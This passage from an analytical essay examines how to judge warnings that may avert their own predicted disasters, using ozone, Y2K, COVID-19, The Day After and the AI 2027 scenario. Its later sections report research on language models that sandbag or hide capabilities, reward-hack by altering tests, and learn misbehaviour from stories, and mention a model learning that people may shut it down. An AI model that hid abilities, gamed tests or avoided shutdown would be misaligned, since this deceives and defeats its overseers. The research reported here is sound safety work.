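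Northcott (2022) raises a different objection in *Reflexivity and fragility*. He thinks subjects are hard to study because of *fragility*, meaning that nobody can predict when a cause will have its usual effect. People's ideas about dogs have changed dogs over perhaps 15,000 years of breeding, but breeders can mostly predict their results. Truces between soldiers in the First World War were unpredictable, although no theorist was influencing them.

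He is right about forecasting. If a town always responds to flood warnings in the same way, its forecaster has an easy job. But a predictable reaction doesn't make a theory easier to test, and it can make testing impossible. In the example of the sound bank, the collapse proves nothing because everyone knows exactly what the depositors will do.

### "The warning worked"

A sceptic will say that this reasoning means people who predict disaster can never be proved wrong, because they can claim they were right if it happens and that people heeded the warning if it doesn't.

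Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They have a stake in the argument, since, as they say at the start, their opponents believe the work Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu do will destroy the world. But they ask only for testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, and say that a theory without any is "functionally unfalsifiable".

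Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AI, including blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", as evidence that such systems have alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. They also complain that the two didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had always been compatible with that.

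The demand for earlier predictions is fair, whatever one thinks of the six examples. *AI 2027* meets it better than the book does, but mostly on the speed of progress. It offers much less to check about misaligned goals before the disaster, but it does include a random-noise test, which first raises suspicion about Agent-4 in the story. Researchers can try that test on real models long before any model could kill people.

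With the numbers used earlier, a response followed by a quiet year leaves the theory's probability almost unchanged, at 49%. Showing that readers responded therefore keeps the theory from losing credibility but doesn't add any, unless the readers had their own evidence. If nobody checks, the excuse that a response prevented the event gets weaker with each quiet outcome. Suppose the same theory produces five separate warnings, each with a ratio of 0.84 when nothing happens. After five quiet outcomes the combined ratio is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, which lowers a 50% probability to about 30%.

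Even so, a determined author could always find some response after the fact, as with unstated conditions, unless the terms are on record beforehand. In a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask for forecasts that show how the outcome would change under different policies. They also want planners to name observable triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Those triggers would tell people who expect slow progress that they were wrong. Authors of warnings need the same thing in the other direction, and should publish the following with the warning:

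1. The probability of the disaster if nobody responds, and its probability if people do.
2. What would count as a response, including who would have to act, by when and how much. Open letters, conferences and growing concern shouldn't count.
3. What the response would visibly change first, so that a law which nobody enforces can't take credit for a quiet year.
4. Some earlier predictions that no response could affect and on which the author's critics expect something different.
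5. The result that would make the author give up the theory or cut its probability, and by how much.

An entry for *AI 2027* might look like this, with invented numbers. *AI 2027* gives a 60% chance that, by June 2028, algorithms will be improving at least ten times as fast as they would without AI, if no government or leading company restricts the use of AI in AI research for at least three months before then. It gives 20% if one does. A critic gives 5% in either case.

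If there is no restriction and no tenfold speed-up, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, and the probability that the authors rather than the critic are right falls from 50% to 30%. If there is a restriction and still no speed-up, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, and the probability falls only to 46%. The miss counts against the authors in both cases, and they can't decide in July 2028 that a two-week pause at one company was the restriction.

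Critics should have to make the same sort of commitment. Someone who expects AI to stay controllable can say which test result, in which year, would change their mind. If only the disaster itself would persuade them, their view is no easier to refute in time than the one they are attacking.

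## Would the feared future have come without a response?

When people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't come, someone has to estimate what would have happened if they had done nothing. The best-known defence of people who raise such alarms comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he wrote that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He thought that "to have been wrong may be their merit".

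Dupuy, who quotes this passage, describes the alarmist's position as hopeless. If the disaster comes, nobody thanks him and some people may blame him for causing it, and if it doesn't, people laugh at him. Waiting can't test a warning meant to prevent a disaster because, as Dupuy adds, it is a claim only about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

### Why Jonas would heed the worse forecast

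Jonas thought modern technology had effects that reach further than anyone can predict, and that some of them can't be undone. He also thought nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He therefore argued that when forecasts disagree and one of them predicts the end of humanity, people should act on that one.

According to Dinneen (2014), *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas thought nuclear war frightens people without any effort, while a slow disaster that falls on their descendants does not. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine such a disaster and let the thought affect them. He called this a "heuristics of fear". In his view, fear helps people find out what they value, because they know what they don't want sooner than what they do. He conceded that this was one-sided, and cited Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault we are more likely to commit.

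A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books wondered whether anyone can safely base their standards for a good life on extreme threats. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more practical objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation even when nobody can show that harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that such a rule "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates a risk.

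Jonas's rule is narrower because it covers only threats to humanity as a whole, but it may still be too broad for AI. One adviser may warn a president that racing will end in a takeover by misaligned AI. Another may warn that slowing down will let a dictatorship build superintelligence first and rule forever. Jonas's advice to heed the prophecy of doom doesn't help her choose, because both warnings are prophecies of doom.

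Jonas's rule also has no obvious end. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, notes that governments applying the precautionary principle are supposed to adjust their measures as scientists learn more. For Jonas, the uncertainty never goes away and the mere possibility of the worst case is enough to justify precaution, so it is hard to see what finding could ever allow people to relax.

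Jonas's politics drew the sharpest criticism. He doubted that comfortable people would give up their comforts for future generations, and he considered both a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and Plato's noble lie as last resorts, though he also hoped that the grim truth might inspire the many and not just the few. Dinneen defends him by reading the passages on tyranny and lying as warnings too, meant to frighten people into restraint before harsher rule becomes necessary. But if Dinneen is right, readers can't easily tell which of Jonas's claims he believed, and people who suspect a forecaster of saying things for effect have less reason to listen.

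These objections don't make the mockery any fairer, but Jonas wrote only that being wrong "may" be the alarmists' merit. They deserve credit if the danger was real and the response was large enough to matter, and in several cases researchers have tried to find out whether both were true.

### Rerunning the past without the response

The ozone layer is the example that best supports Jonas. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later amendments ended most production.

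Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...*, simulated the world without these rules. Their model links atmospheric chemistry, temperature and winds, because losing ozone cools the air, which changes the winds and the speed of further losses. In earlier comparisons, the model reproduced observed ozone and chlorine well, although it slightly overestimated ozone and made the Antarctic winter vortex too cold and too long-lasting. A simpler model of a different design gave similar results for the world without rules.

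In the simulation, production of ozone-depleting gases grows by 3% a year from 1974. The world has lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. According to NASA, the ozone hole covers the whole globe by 2040, and midday summer ultraviolet levels in the middle latitudes eventually reach three times what people now call extreme.

The assumed growth rate of 3% a year is cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. At 3%, production in 2020 would be about 3.9 times the 1974 level, compared with about 22 times at the 7% that an earlier study used.

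The simulation also assumes, less obviously, that nobody ever warned about CFCs. Some consumers and companies would have given them up after 1974 even without a treaty, so the simulation measures the combined effect of the warning and the rules. Later events suggest that the rules mattered a good deal. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*, traced much of a worldwide rise in emissions of this banned gas after 2012 to that region. Some manufacturers evidently still wanted to use CFCs where enforcement lapsed.

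The size of the response mattered too. The 1987 treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. If governments had stopped there, chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising, and much of the damage that alarmists feared would still have happened.

Climate projections pose a different problem, because they depend on future emissions, which the modellers can't know. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, graded 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten of them matched the warming that followed. They then graded the physics separately by working out how much warming each projection implied for a given rise in *forcing*, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences. On that measure, 14 of the 17 matched observations.

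Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming per decade because it assumes that forcing will rise by 0.6 units per decade. Forcing actually rises by 0.4 units per decade, and the world warms by 0.2°C per decade. The projection was 50% too high, but the model's physics was right, because both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.5°C per unit of forcing.

The middle scenario in climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projections had about 50% more warming than occurred, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many CFCs and related gases. The Montreal Protocol helped limit CFCs, so part of the error came from the response to a warning about ozone.

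Hansen's defenders can excuse his missed forecast because scientists have measured the gases in the air. Defenders of *AI 2027* also need a measured input, such as the computing power companies gave to automated research, before they can say that slower AI progress in 2027 does not refute its theory.

### Comparing places that did less

Sometimes no model is good enough to simulate the past without the response, and the best evidence comes from places that responded less. One example is the Year 2000 computer bug, which arose because many older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 could look like 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300–600 billion worldwide on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The US Senate's special committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare*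 (2005) that Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems.

The bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. But a country that spent little on repairs still benefited from other people's work. Suppose software makers fixed 80% of the faults through repairs sent to all their customers, and local work fixed the other 20%. A country that did no local work would still have 80% of its faults fixed, so comparing it with a careful neighbour would show only the value of fixing the remaining 20%.

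So the comparison can't show that the worldwide effort was unnecessary. It is better evidence on the narrower question of whether those that spent heavily could have left minor systems alone and repaired the few that failed. Quiggin thought they could, and Italy's smooth start to the year supports his view.

The argument over the epidemic forecasts of March 2020 depended on what "no response" means. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Britain locked down a week later. By the end of June it had recorded roughly 40,000 to 55,000 deaths, depending on how officials counted them. Some critics said the forecast had been wrong by a factor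 of ten, and some defenders credited the lockdown with the whole difference.

Neither reading fits the report, which called the unchecked case unlikely because it assumed no official measures and no "spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Frightened people stay at home without orders. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared American shops in neighbouring areas under different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions accounted for only seven.

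Sweden is the usual comparison, since it never ordered people to stay at home. In *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*, Gardner, Willem and colleagues (2020) adapted the Imperial approach and projected a median of 96,000 deaths under Sweden's policy. By the end of June, Sweden had counted fewer than 6,000. Yet that was around five times as many deaths per head as in Denmark and ten times as many as in Norway. Sweden had also limited gatherings and closed schools for older pupils, so its death toll reflects a lighter response rather than no response.

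The danger was real, though. The 510,000 projected deaths would have been nearly 0.8% of the British population, and Peru had lost about 0.6% of its population by the end of 2021 despite a strict lockdown.

The unchecked case is therefore a poor baseline for judging the lockdown. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody changed their behaviour, 150,000 if people took only voluntary precautions, and 50,000 with a lockdown as well. The lockdown saved 100,000 lives, not 450,000. The warning could be credited with more if the voluntary precautions were partly due to it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* discusses what the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls *sleepwalk bias*, the habit of underestimating how people will adapt. Writers with this bias exaggerate the danger beforehand and may take too much credit afterwards, because both claims start from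 a world in which nobody reacts.

### When the response never came

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a difficult case for anyone who wants to claim that a warning worked. The team's computer model, World3, links population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In its "standard run", growth continues into the 21st century and is followed by collapse. Other runs simulate the effects of better technology or deliberate limits on growth.

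Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, found that data for 1970–2000 resembled the standard run much more than the runs with better technology or deliberate limits. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios. The scenario that assumes larger natural resources and the one that assumes rapid technological progress fitted best, and the one with deliberate limits fitted worst.

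The world mostly didn't respond, so a response can't explain the absence of collapse. That absence doesn't count against the book either, because the standard run had no collapse before 2000. In the two scenarios that best fit the data, growth stops within the next couple of decades, followed by collapse in one and a milder decline in the other. Matching the data up to now is little evidence of which is right, because the scenarios hardly differed until recently. The same is true of the part of *AI 2027* that reviewers have been able to grade.

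### How to reconstruct what would have happened

These cases suggest that a reviewer needs three kinds of evidence. One is a mechanism tested on data that don't depend on the disputed response. Laboratory work and the hole over Antarctica supported the ozone theory without assuming that the treaty worked. World3's critics have long complained that it lacks such support, since a model can fit a rising curve without explaining why the curve should turn.

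A dated record of the response and its size also helps answer this question. It should include what people did without orders and any steps that made the danger worse. If the feared event had already failed to happen when a measure began, the measure can't have prevented it. The size of the response matters because a weak measure may get credit for preventing a danger that was never there.

The third comparison is with places or periods that had less response. A reviewer has to ask whether these benefited from what others did, as Italy probably did, and whether they differed in other ways. With more than one comparison, it makes sense to report a range for the harm avoided, because a single figure depends too much on the chosen baseline.

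### A record for reviewers of AI 2027

Suppose it is the middle of 2028, no takeover has happened, and a reviewer wants to know why. The record since April 2025 should include at least these entries, whether or not anyone acted because of the scenario:

- 23 July 2025: the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan to speed up AI development and remove regulations that hinder it. It belongs on the list because it pushed the other way.
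- 2 August 2025: European Union rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply. Makers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but the European Commission could not fine them for another year.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and which protects employees who speak up. It took effect in January 2026.
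- 12 June 2026: the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes an executive order from that month that seeks voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release.
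- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- 29 September 2026: companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?* The commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.
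- 19 November 2026: an American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*
- 31 December 2026: the deadline under the accord for six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.
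- 31 January 2027: the deadline for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls.

Bills in Congress and statements after summits should stay on a separate list until somebody acts on them. For the entries above, the reviewer needs to know what changed, such as whether the auditors saw unreleased models and whether any company delayed a project because of the auditors' findings.

Most of these measures deal with the sale of models or with Chinese access to chips. In *AI 2027* the danger grows inside the leading company, which uses its best model for research before selling it. Withdrawing a product for 19 days doesn't stop its maker from using it internally. Auditing comes closest to the committee's decision about Agent-4, if the standards let auditors examine how companies use AI in their own research. As of early December 2026, none of the measures has limited that use, so none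 would yet explain a slower 2027.

If a real restriction does come, the reviewer can estimate how much of the gap between the story and reality it explains. In the story, AI's speed-up of research goes from threefold to fiftyfold in eight months. At 75% of that pace, this takes about 10.7 months and ends in June 2028. Suppose the real speed-up that month is only fivefold, and the reviewer finds that governments had stopped automated research for three months. If the speed-up otherwise grows by the same percentage each month, a three-month pause lowers it by a factor of about 2.2. The shortfall is a factor of 10, so a factor of about 4.5 remains unexplained. The pause would have had to last almost nine months to explain the whole shortfall.

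Comparisons will be harder to find. Chinese companies didn't sign the accord, but the best of them are some months behind the American leaders, so a year without serious incidents there may only mean that their models weren't capable enough. They may also copy safety methods that the signatories publish, as Italy could use other countries' repairs. Comparing a company before and after its auditors arrive is probably better, although its models will have changed too.

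### What people can test before a takeover

Some steps in the race ending resemble the ozone problem, because researchers can test the mechanism while it is still harmless. They can measure how much AI speeds up research by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without it, as METR did with programmers. They can also cut a team's computing power and measure how much its work slows, which would give evidence on the disputed question of whether a shortage of chips would prevent a fiftyfold speed-up.

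Researchers can partly test whether an AI could hide what it can do, using the random-noise test from the story. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues told real models to underperform, then recovered much of the lost performance by adding noise to their weights. The method isn't dependable, however. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another tried to find them. The second team couldn't reliably tell those models from honest ones, though further training did bring out the hidden abilities.

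In both experiments, people had planted the deception. Finding it shows that a test can work, but not that a model would develop hidden goals on its own. A model that did might also hide them differently. Researchers can look for unprompted deception in ordinary training, but finding none in today's models may not rule it out in stronger ones.

It is harder to test whether the people in charge would keep using a suspect AI. Players in a tabletop exercise don't have shareholders or a real Chinese rival. Real decisions are better evidence, so a reviewer should collect every case in which a company or government found a serious problem and had to choose between delaying and carrying on, though there may be only a handful by 2028.

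Biologists can measure how much AI helps someone trying to make a pathogen, and engineers can test air filters and early-warning sensors. But nobody can run a trial of the last step, in which an AI kills nearly everyone, so estimating the probability of extinction from these results still takes judgement about how a much more capable AI would behave.

Even Newman and colleagues' well-tested model gave a surprising result when they ran it far beyond the range of past data. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. They could explain the collapse because cooling air had set off the same reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. For AI that is much better than people at planning and deception, there is no similar smaller event to compare with. A reviewer in 2028 may be able to estimate how fast research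 would have gone without a response and still have little idea whether it would have ended in a takeover.

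## Tracing what the text caused, including harm

A dated record of responses to a scenario shows what people did, but not why. For example, a government may one day restrict automated AI research for reasons that have nothing to do with *AI 2027*. To credit or blame a text, a reviewer has to find out who read it, what they said about it, what they did next, and whether they would have done it anyway. The last question is the hardest, and most people who make claims about influence skip it.

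An official who reads a scenario and then backs a law might have backed it anyway. Suppose she has a 40% chance of backing the law if she never reads the scenario and a 50% chance if she does, and that reading it couldn't have turned her against the law. If she reads it and backs the law, the chance that the scenario made the difference is (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%. An author who credits the scenario because she read it and then backed the law is in effect treating that chance as 100%.

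Close reading can't measure a text's effects. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare a MIRI statement on extinction risk, a manifesto for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of an institute concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that such stories can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test it by studying readers.

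Officials sometimes repeat the words of a warning, which at least proves that it reached them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament that September, and they treat this as a sign that such warnings already influence policy. But the Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, so the statement can't be the reason Europe decided to regulate AI.

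### A film that 100 million people watched

Researchers have studied the effects of one warning scenario unusually well. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and people nearby die slowly of radiation sickness. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

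Both the White House and campaigners for a nuclear freeze expected the film to change minds. The campaigners, who wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties. According to a University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell, the White House prepared talking points for officials and friendly columnists and a guide for military bases on answering questions.

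The television film *The Day After* changed very few minds about nuclear war. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast, on the same evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed, though support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film and reached much the same conclusion about policy. People thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and pictured its aftermath more bleakly. Some called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

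Fiske gives several reasons. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so the film had few people left to persuade. It also didn't address policy or whether ordinary people could do anything. In her review, the people who campaigned were those who often thought about nuclear war and believed citizens could help prevent it. This fits the earlier point that frightened people need something definite to do.

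Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found larger effects. People rated their chances of surviving a war lower and felt less able to help prevent one, yet more of them said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. This conflicts with Fiske's summary that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of their political influence.

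The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared among people who hadn't watched, probably because weeks of news coverage had reached them too. Suppose the share of people who often think about nuclear war rises from 20% to 35% among viewers and from 20% to 32% among everyone else. A researcher who compares the two groups afterwards will find an effect of 3 points, while one who compares viewers before and after will find 15.

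The second figure may be too high, because it includes the effects of other events in those weeks. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament approved the stationing of new American missiles, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

Powell's figures cover a longer period. She averaged the answers to 44 poll questions about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average share of people who thought so was 40.25% in 1982, 38.86% in 1983 and 22.5% by 1991. The questions differed in wording and in how far ahead they looked, so the small fall in 1983 means little. But fear had peaked before the film appeared, and any lasting jump afterwards was too small to show up in the averages.

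### What the film did to Reagan

The film's defenders can still say that it needed to persuade only Reagan, who watched a tape at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the film among the events of that autumn that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

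Reagan wrote in his diary that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. This was already his policy. In a radio address in April 1982, he had said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. People often claim he also wrote in his diary that the film had changed his mind about nuclear war policy, but he did not.

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, gives even less support to the film's admirers. He dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by arguing that it showed why his policies should continue. The entry also records other possible causes of a change. That day his defence secretary and his top general briefed him on the American plan for a nuclear attack, which he found "most sobering". He also thought Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack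 that somebody ought to reassure them, and he discussed with his secretary of state how to open new channels to the Soviet Union. He didn't connect any of this with the film in the entry.

Other events that autumn were also frightening. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a real attack. Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe, and the two countries took more than a year to resume arms talks.

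The film probably deepened a fear that Reagan already had, but there is little sign that it changed his course. We know even this much only because his diary later became public.

### What officials made of AI 2027

The evidence of what *AI 2027* caused is thinner. Vice President Vance read it, and in May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

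Readers of the interview drew opposite conclusions from this answer. Some thought the scenario had backfired because it offered officials a choice between pausing and losing to China, and no official would choose to lose. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, since Washington had approached every new technology for a decade by asking how to beat China.

In Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told an international summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He would probably have said roughly what he said about China in May anyway, so his worry is poor evidence that he got it from the scenario. His "I don't know" was a bigger change from what he had said in Paris. That favours the hopeful reading a little, although Douthat had raised the subject, and politicians often say they don't know when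 they would rather not answer.

We can learn little from either reading about what Vance did. Two months later the White House published its plan for winning the race, and no public record seems to link any of the restrictions since then to the scenario. The clearest next step in the causal chain is Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Senators probably wanted to hear from him because of the scenario, but that is a guess, as is any effect on their votes.

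### Did it feed the race?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who warn that AGI is close have brought about what they fear. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He thinks this may also explain why the Pentagon pressed Anthropic so hard in early 2026 over military uses of its models. He had already described texts like *AI 2027* as "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

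The best reply is that talk of an AI race predates *AI 2027*. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A national commission warned about China in 2021, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025, ten weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

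The scenario didn't start the race, but it could have added to it. According to Transformer, Biden's officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Some of the people and organisations behind that thinking had also worked on the risk that AI might destroy humanity. Marcus therefore has a better case against the warners as a group than against one text from April 2025, when the policy was already in place.

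*AI 2027* itself could most plausibly have done harm through its picture of China. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government centralises the country's AI research. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, and that its main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. An official who treated the chapter as an intelligence report would overestimate China and might arm against it, as in Merton's example of two nations whose expectation of war helps cause one. Nobody seems to have identified an official who did this.

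Investors already valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out, so they didn't need the story. To show that it attracted investment, a critic would need evidence such as an investor's memo that cites it. *Situational Awareness* has a clearer link to investment. Soon after publishing it, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if investors believe his forecast. Kokotajlo's group, which published *AI 2027*, is a nonprofit, and it undermined its own best-known date by publishing corrections.

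### Stories of hostile AI as training data

Language models learn from text on the internet, so a story about a treacherous AI might teach a model how an AI is supposed to behave. The warning would then be self-fulfilling through its effect on the model rather than on the public.

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers reward it for good answers and for solving problems. The group's example is Anthropic's Claude, which shares its maker's interest in animal welfare, although most text on the internet shows no such interest. The group expects post-training to matter even more as companies spend a larger share of their computing power on it.

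The group then discusses the clearest experiment against it, which Nathan Hu and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They wrote fake documents, such as encyclopedia articles and blog posts, about *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. They trained one model on documents saying that Claude often does this, and another on documents saying that it never does. Given a hard task with a tempting way to cheat, the first model cheated more. The tendency dropped sharply after any further training that dealt with the model's behaviour, apart from a slight increase under one method, which the researchers didn't explain. The group adds that this concentrated training makes documents far more prominent than they would be in ordinary pretraining.

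A later experiment that tested pretraining directly weakens that reply. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text with varying amounts of material about AI behaving well or badly. They then had the models choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one in different situations. Models pretrained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised this figure, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. Post-training shrank these differences but didn't remove them.

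So stories about AI can affect models through pretraining, and the effect can outlast later training. These were small models, though, and the researchers added the documents in bulk. A rough calculation supports the group's other defence, that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean". Suppose a scenario is 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and that copies, summaries and arguments about it come to 10,000 times as much text, or 500 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so all this text would be about one part in 30,000 of the training data.

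The calculation gives every story about AI equal weight, but a famous one may have more influence. The group concedes in a footnote that if its scenario proved eerily accurate, a model might identify with the AI in it. It reports that one expert worries more about documents that name a particular model than about AI stories in general. MIRI's reviewer warned that a capable model could also learn from the plot that people may shut it down.

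The 2026 result also supports the group's proposed remedy, which is for developers to filter bad stories out of training data and add good ones. If bad stories make models worse, adding good ones should help. This is much easier than persuading everyone on the internet to stop writing about dangerous AI, but it only works if developers do it, and the group hasn't shown that they do.

### Did the later dates discredit the warning?

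Late in 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that America had built its national policy around a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Transformer quotes Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Marcus fears that when AGI does arrive, people will ignore the warnings, as the villagers ignored the boy who cried wolf.

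The harm is better documented in this case than in the other two, because an influential official was publicly dismissing the warning. The authors share the blame because of their title, since anyone who knew the odds they actually gave for 2027 would have had no reason to feel cheated when 2025 ended without AGI.

But Krishnan's verdict was premature. A forecaster's change of mind doesn't prove a forecast wrong, and the year in question hadn't started. The verdict looks worse now, because in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and the authors' forecasts returned to 2027. Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo now gives about even odds that companies will have automated all of AI research before then. Marcus could still be right, but he stated a forecast as fact.

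Marcus also supported his view in 2025 by writing that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models act without human help. That argument looks weak now, but his complaint about credibility still holds. An official who dismissed the warning in 2025 may not look at it again, and one who watches the date move from 2027 to 2030 and back may decide that the forecasters are guessing. If the date slips a second time, the damage to their credibility will probably be greater.

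People also sometimes count things as false alarms that were never predictions. For example, a proposal to regulate models above a certain size is not a prediction that models of that size will cause a disaster. Critics who want to show that past warnings were false alarms should quote a specific prediction whose date has passed.

### A ledger for AI 2027

A reviewer can list these effects in a table, with documented effects in one column and guesses in another. A guess should move to the documented column only when someone finds a record of a particular reader doing something differently.

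| Possible effect | Help or harm | Documented | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
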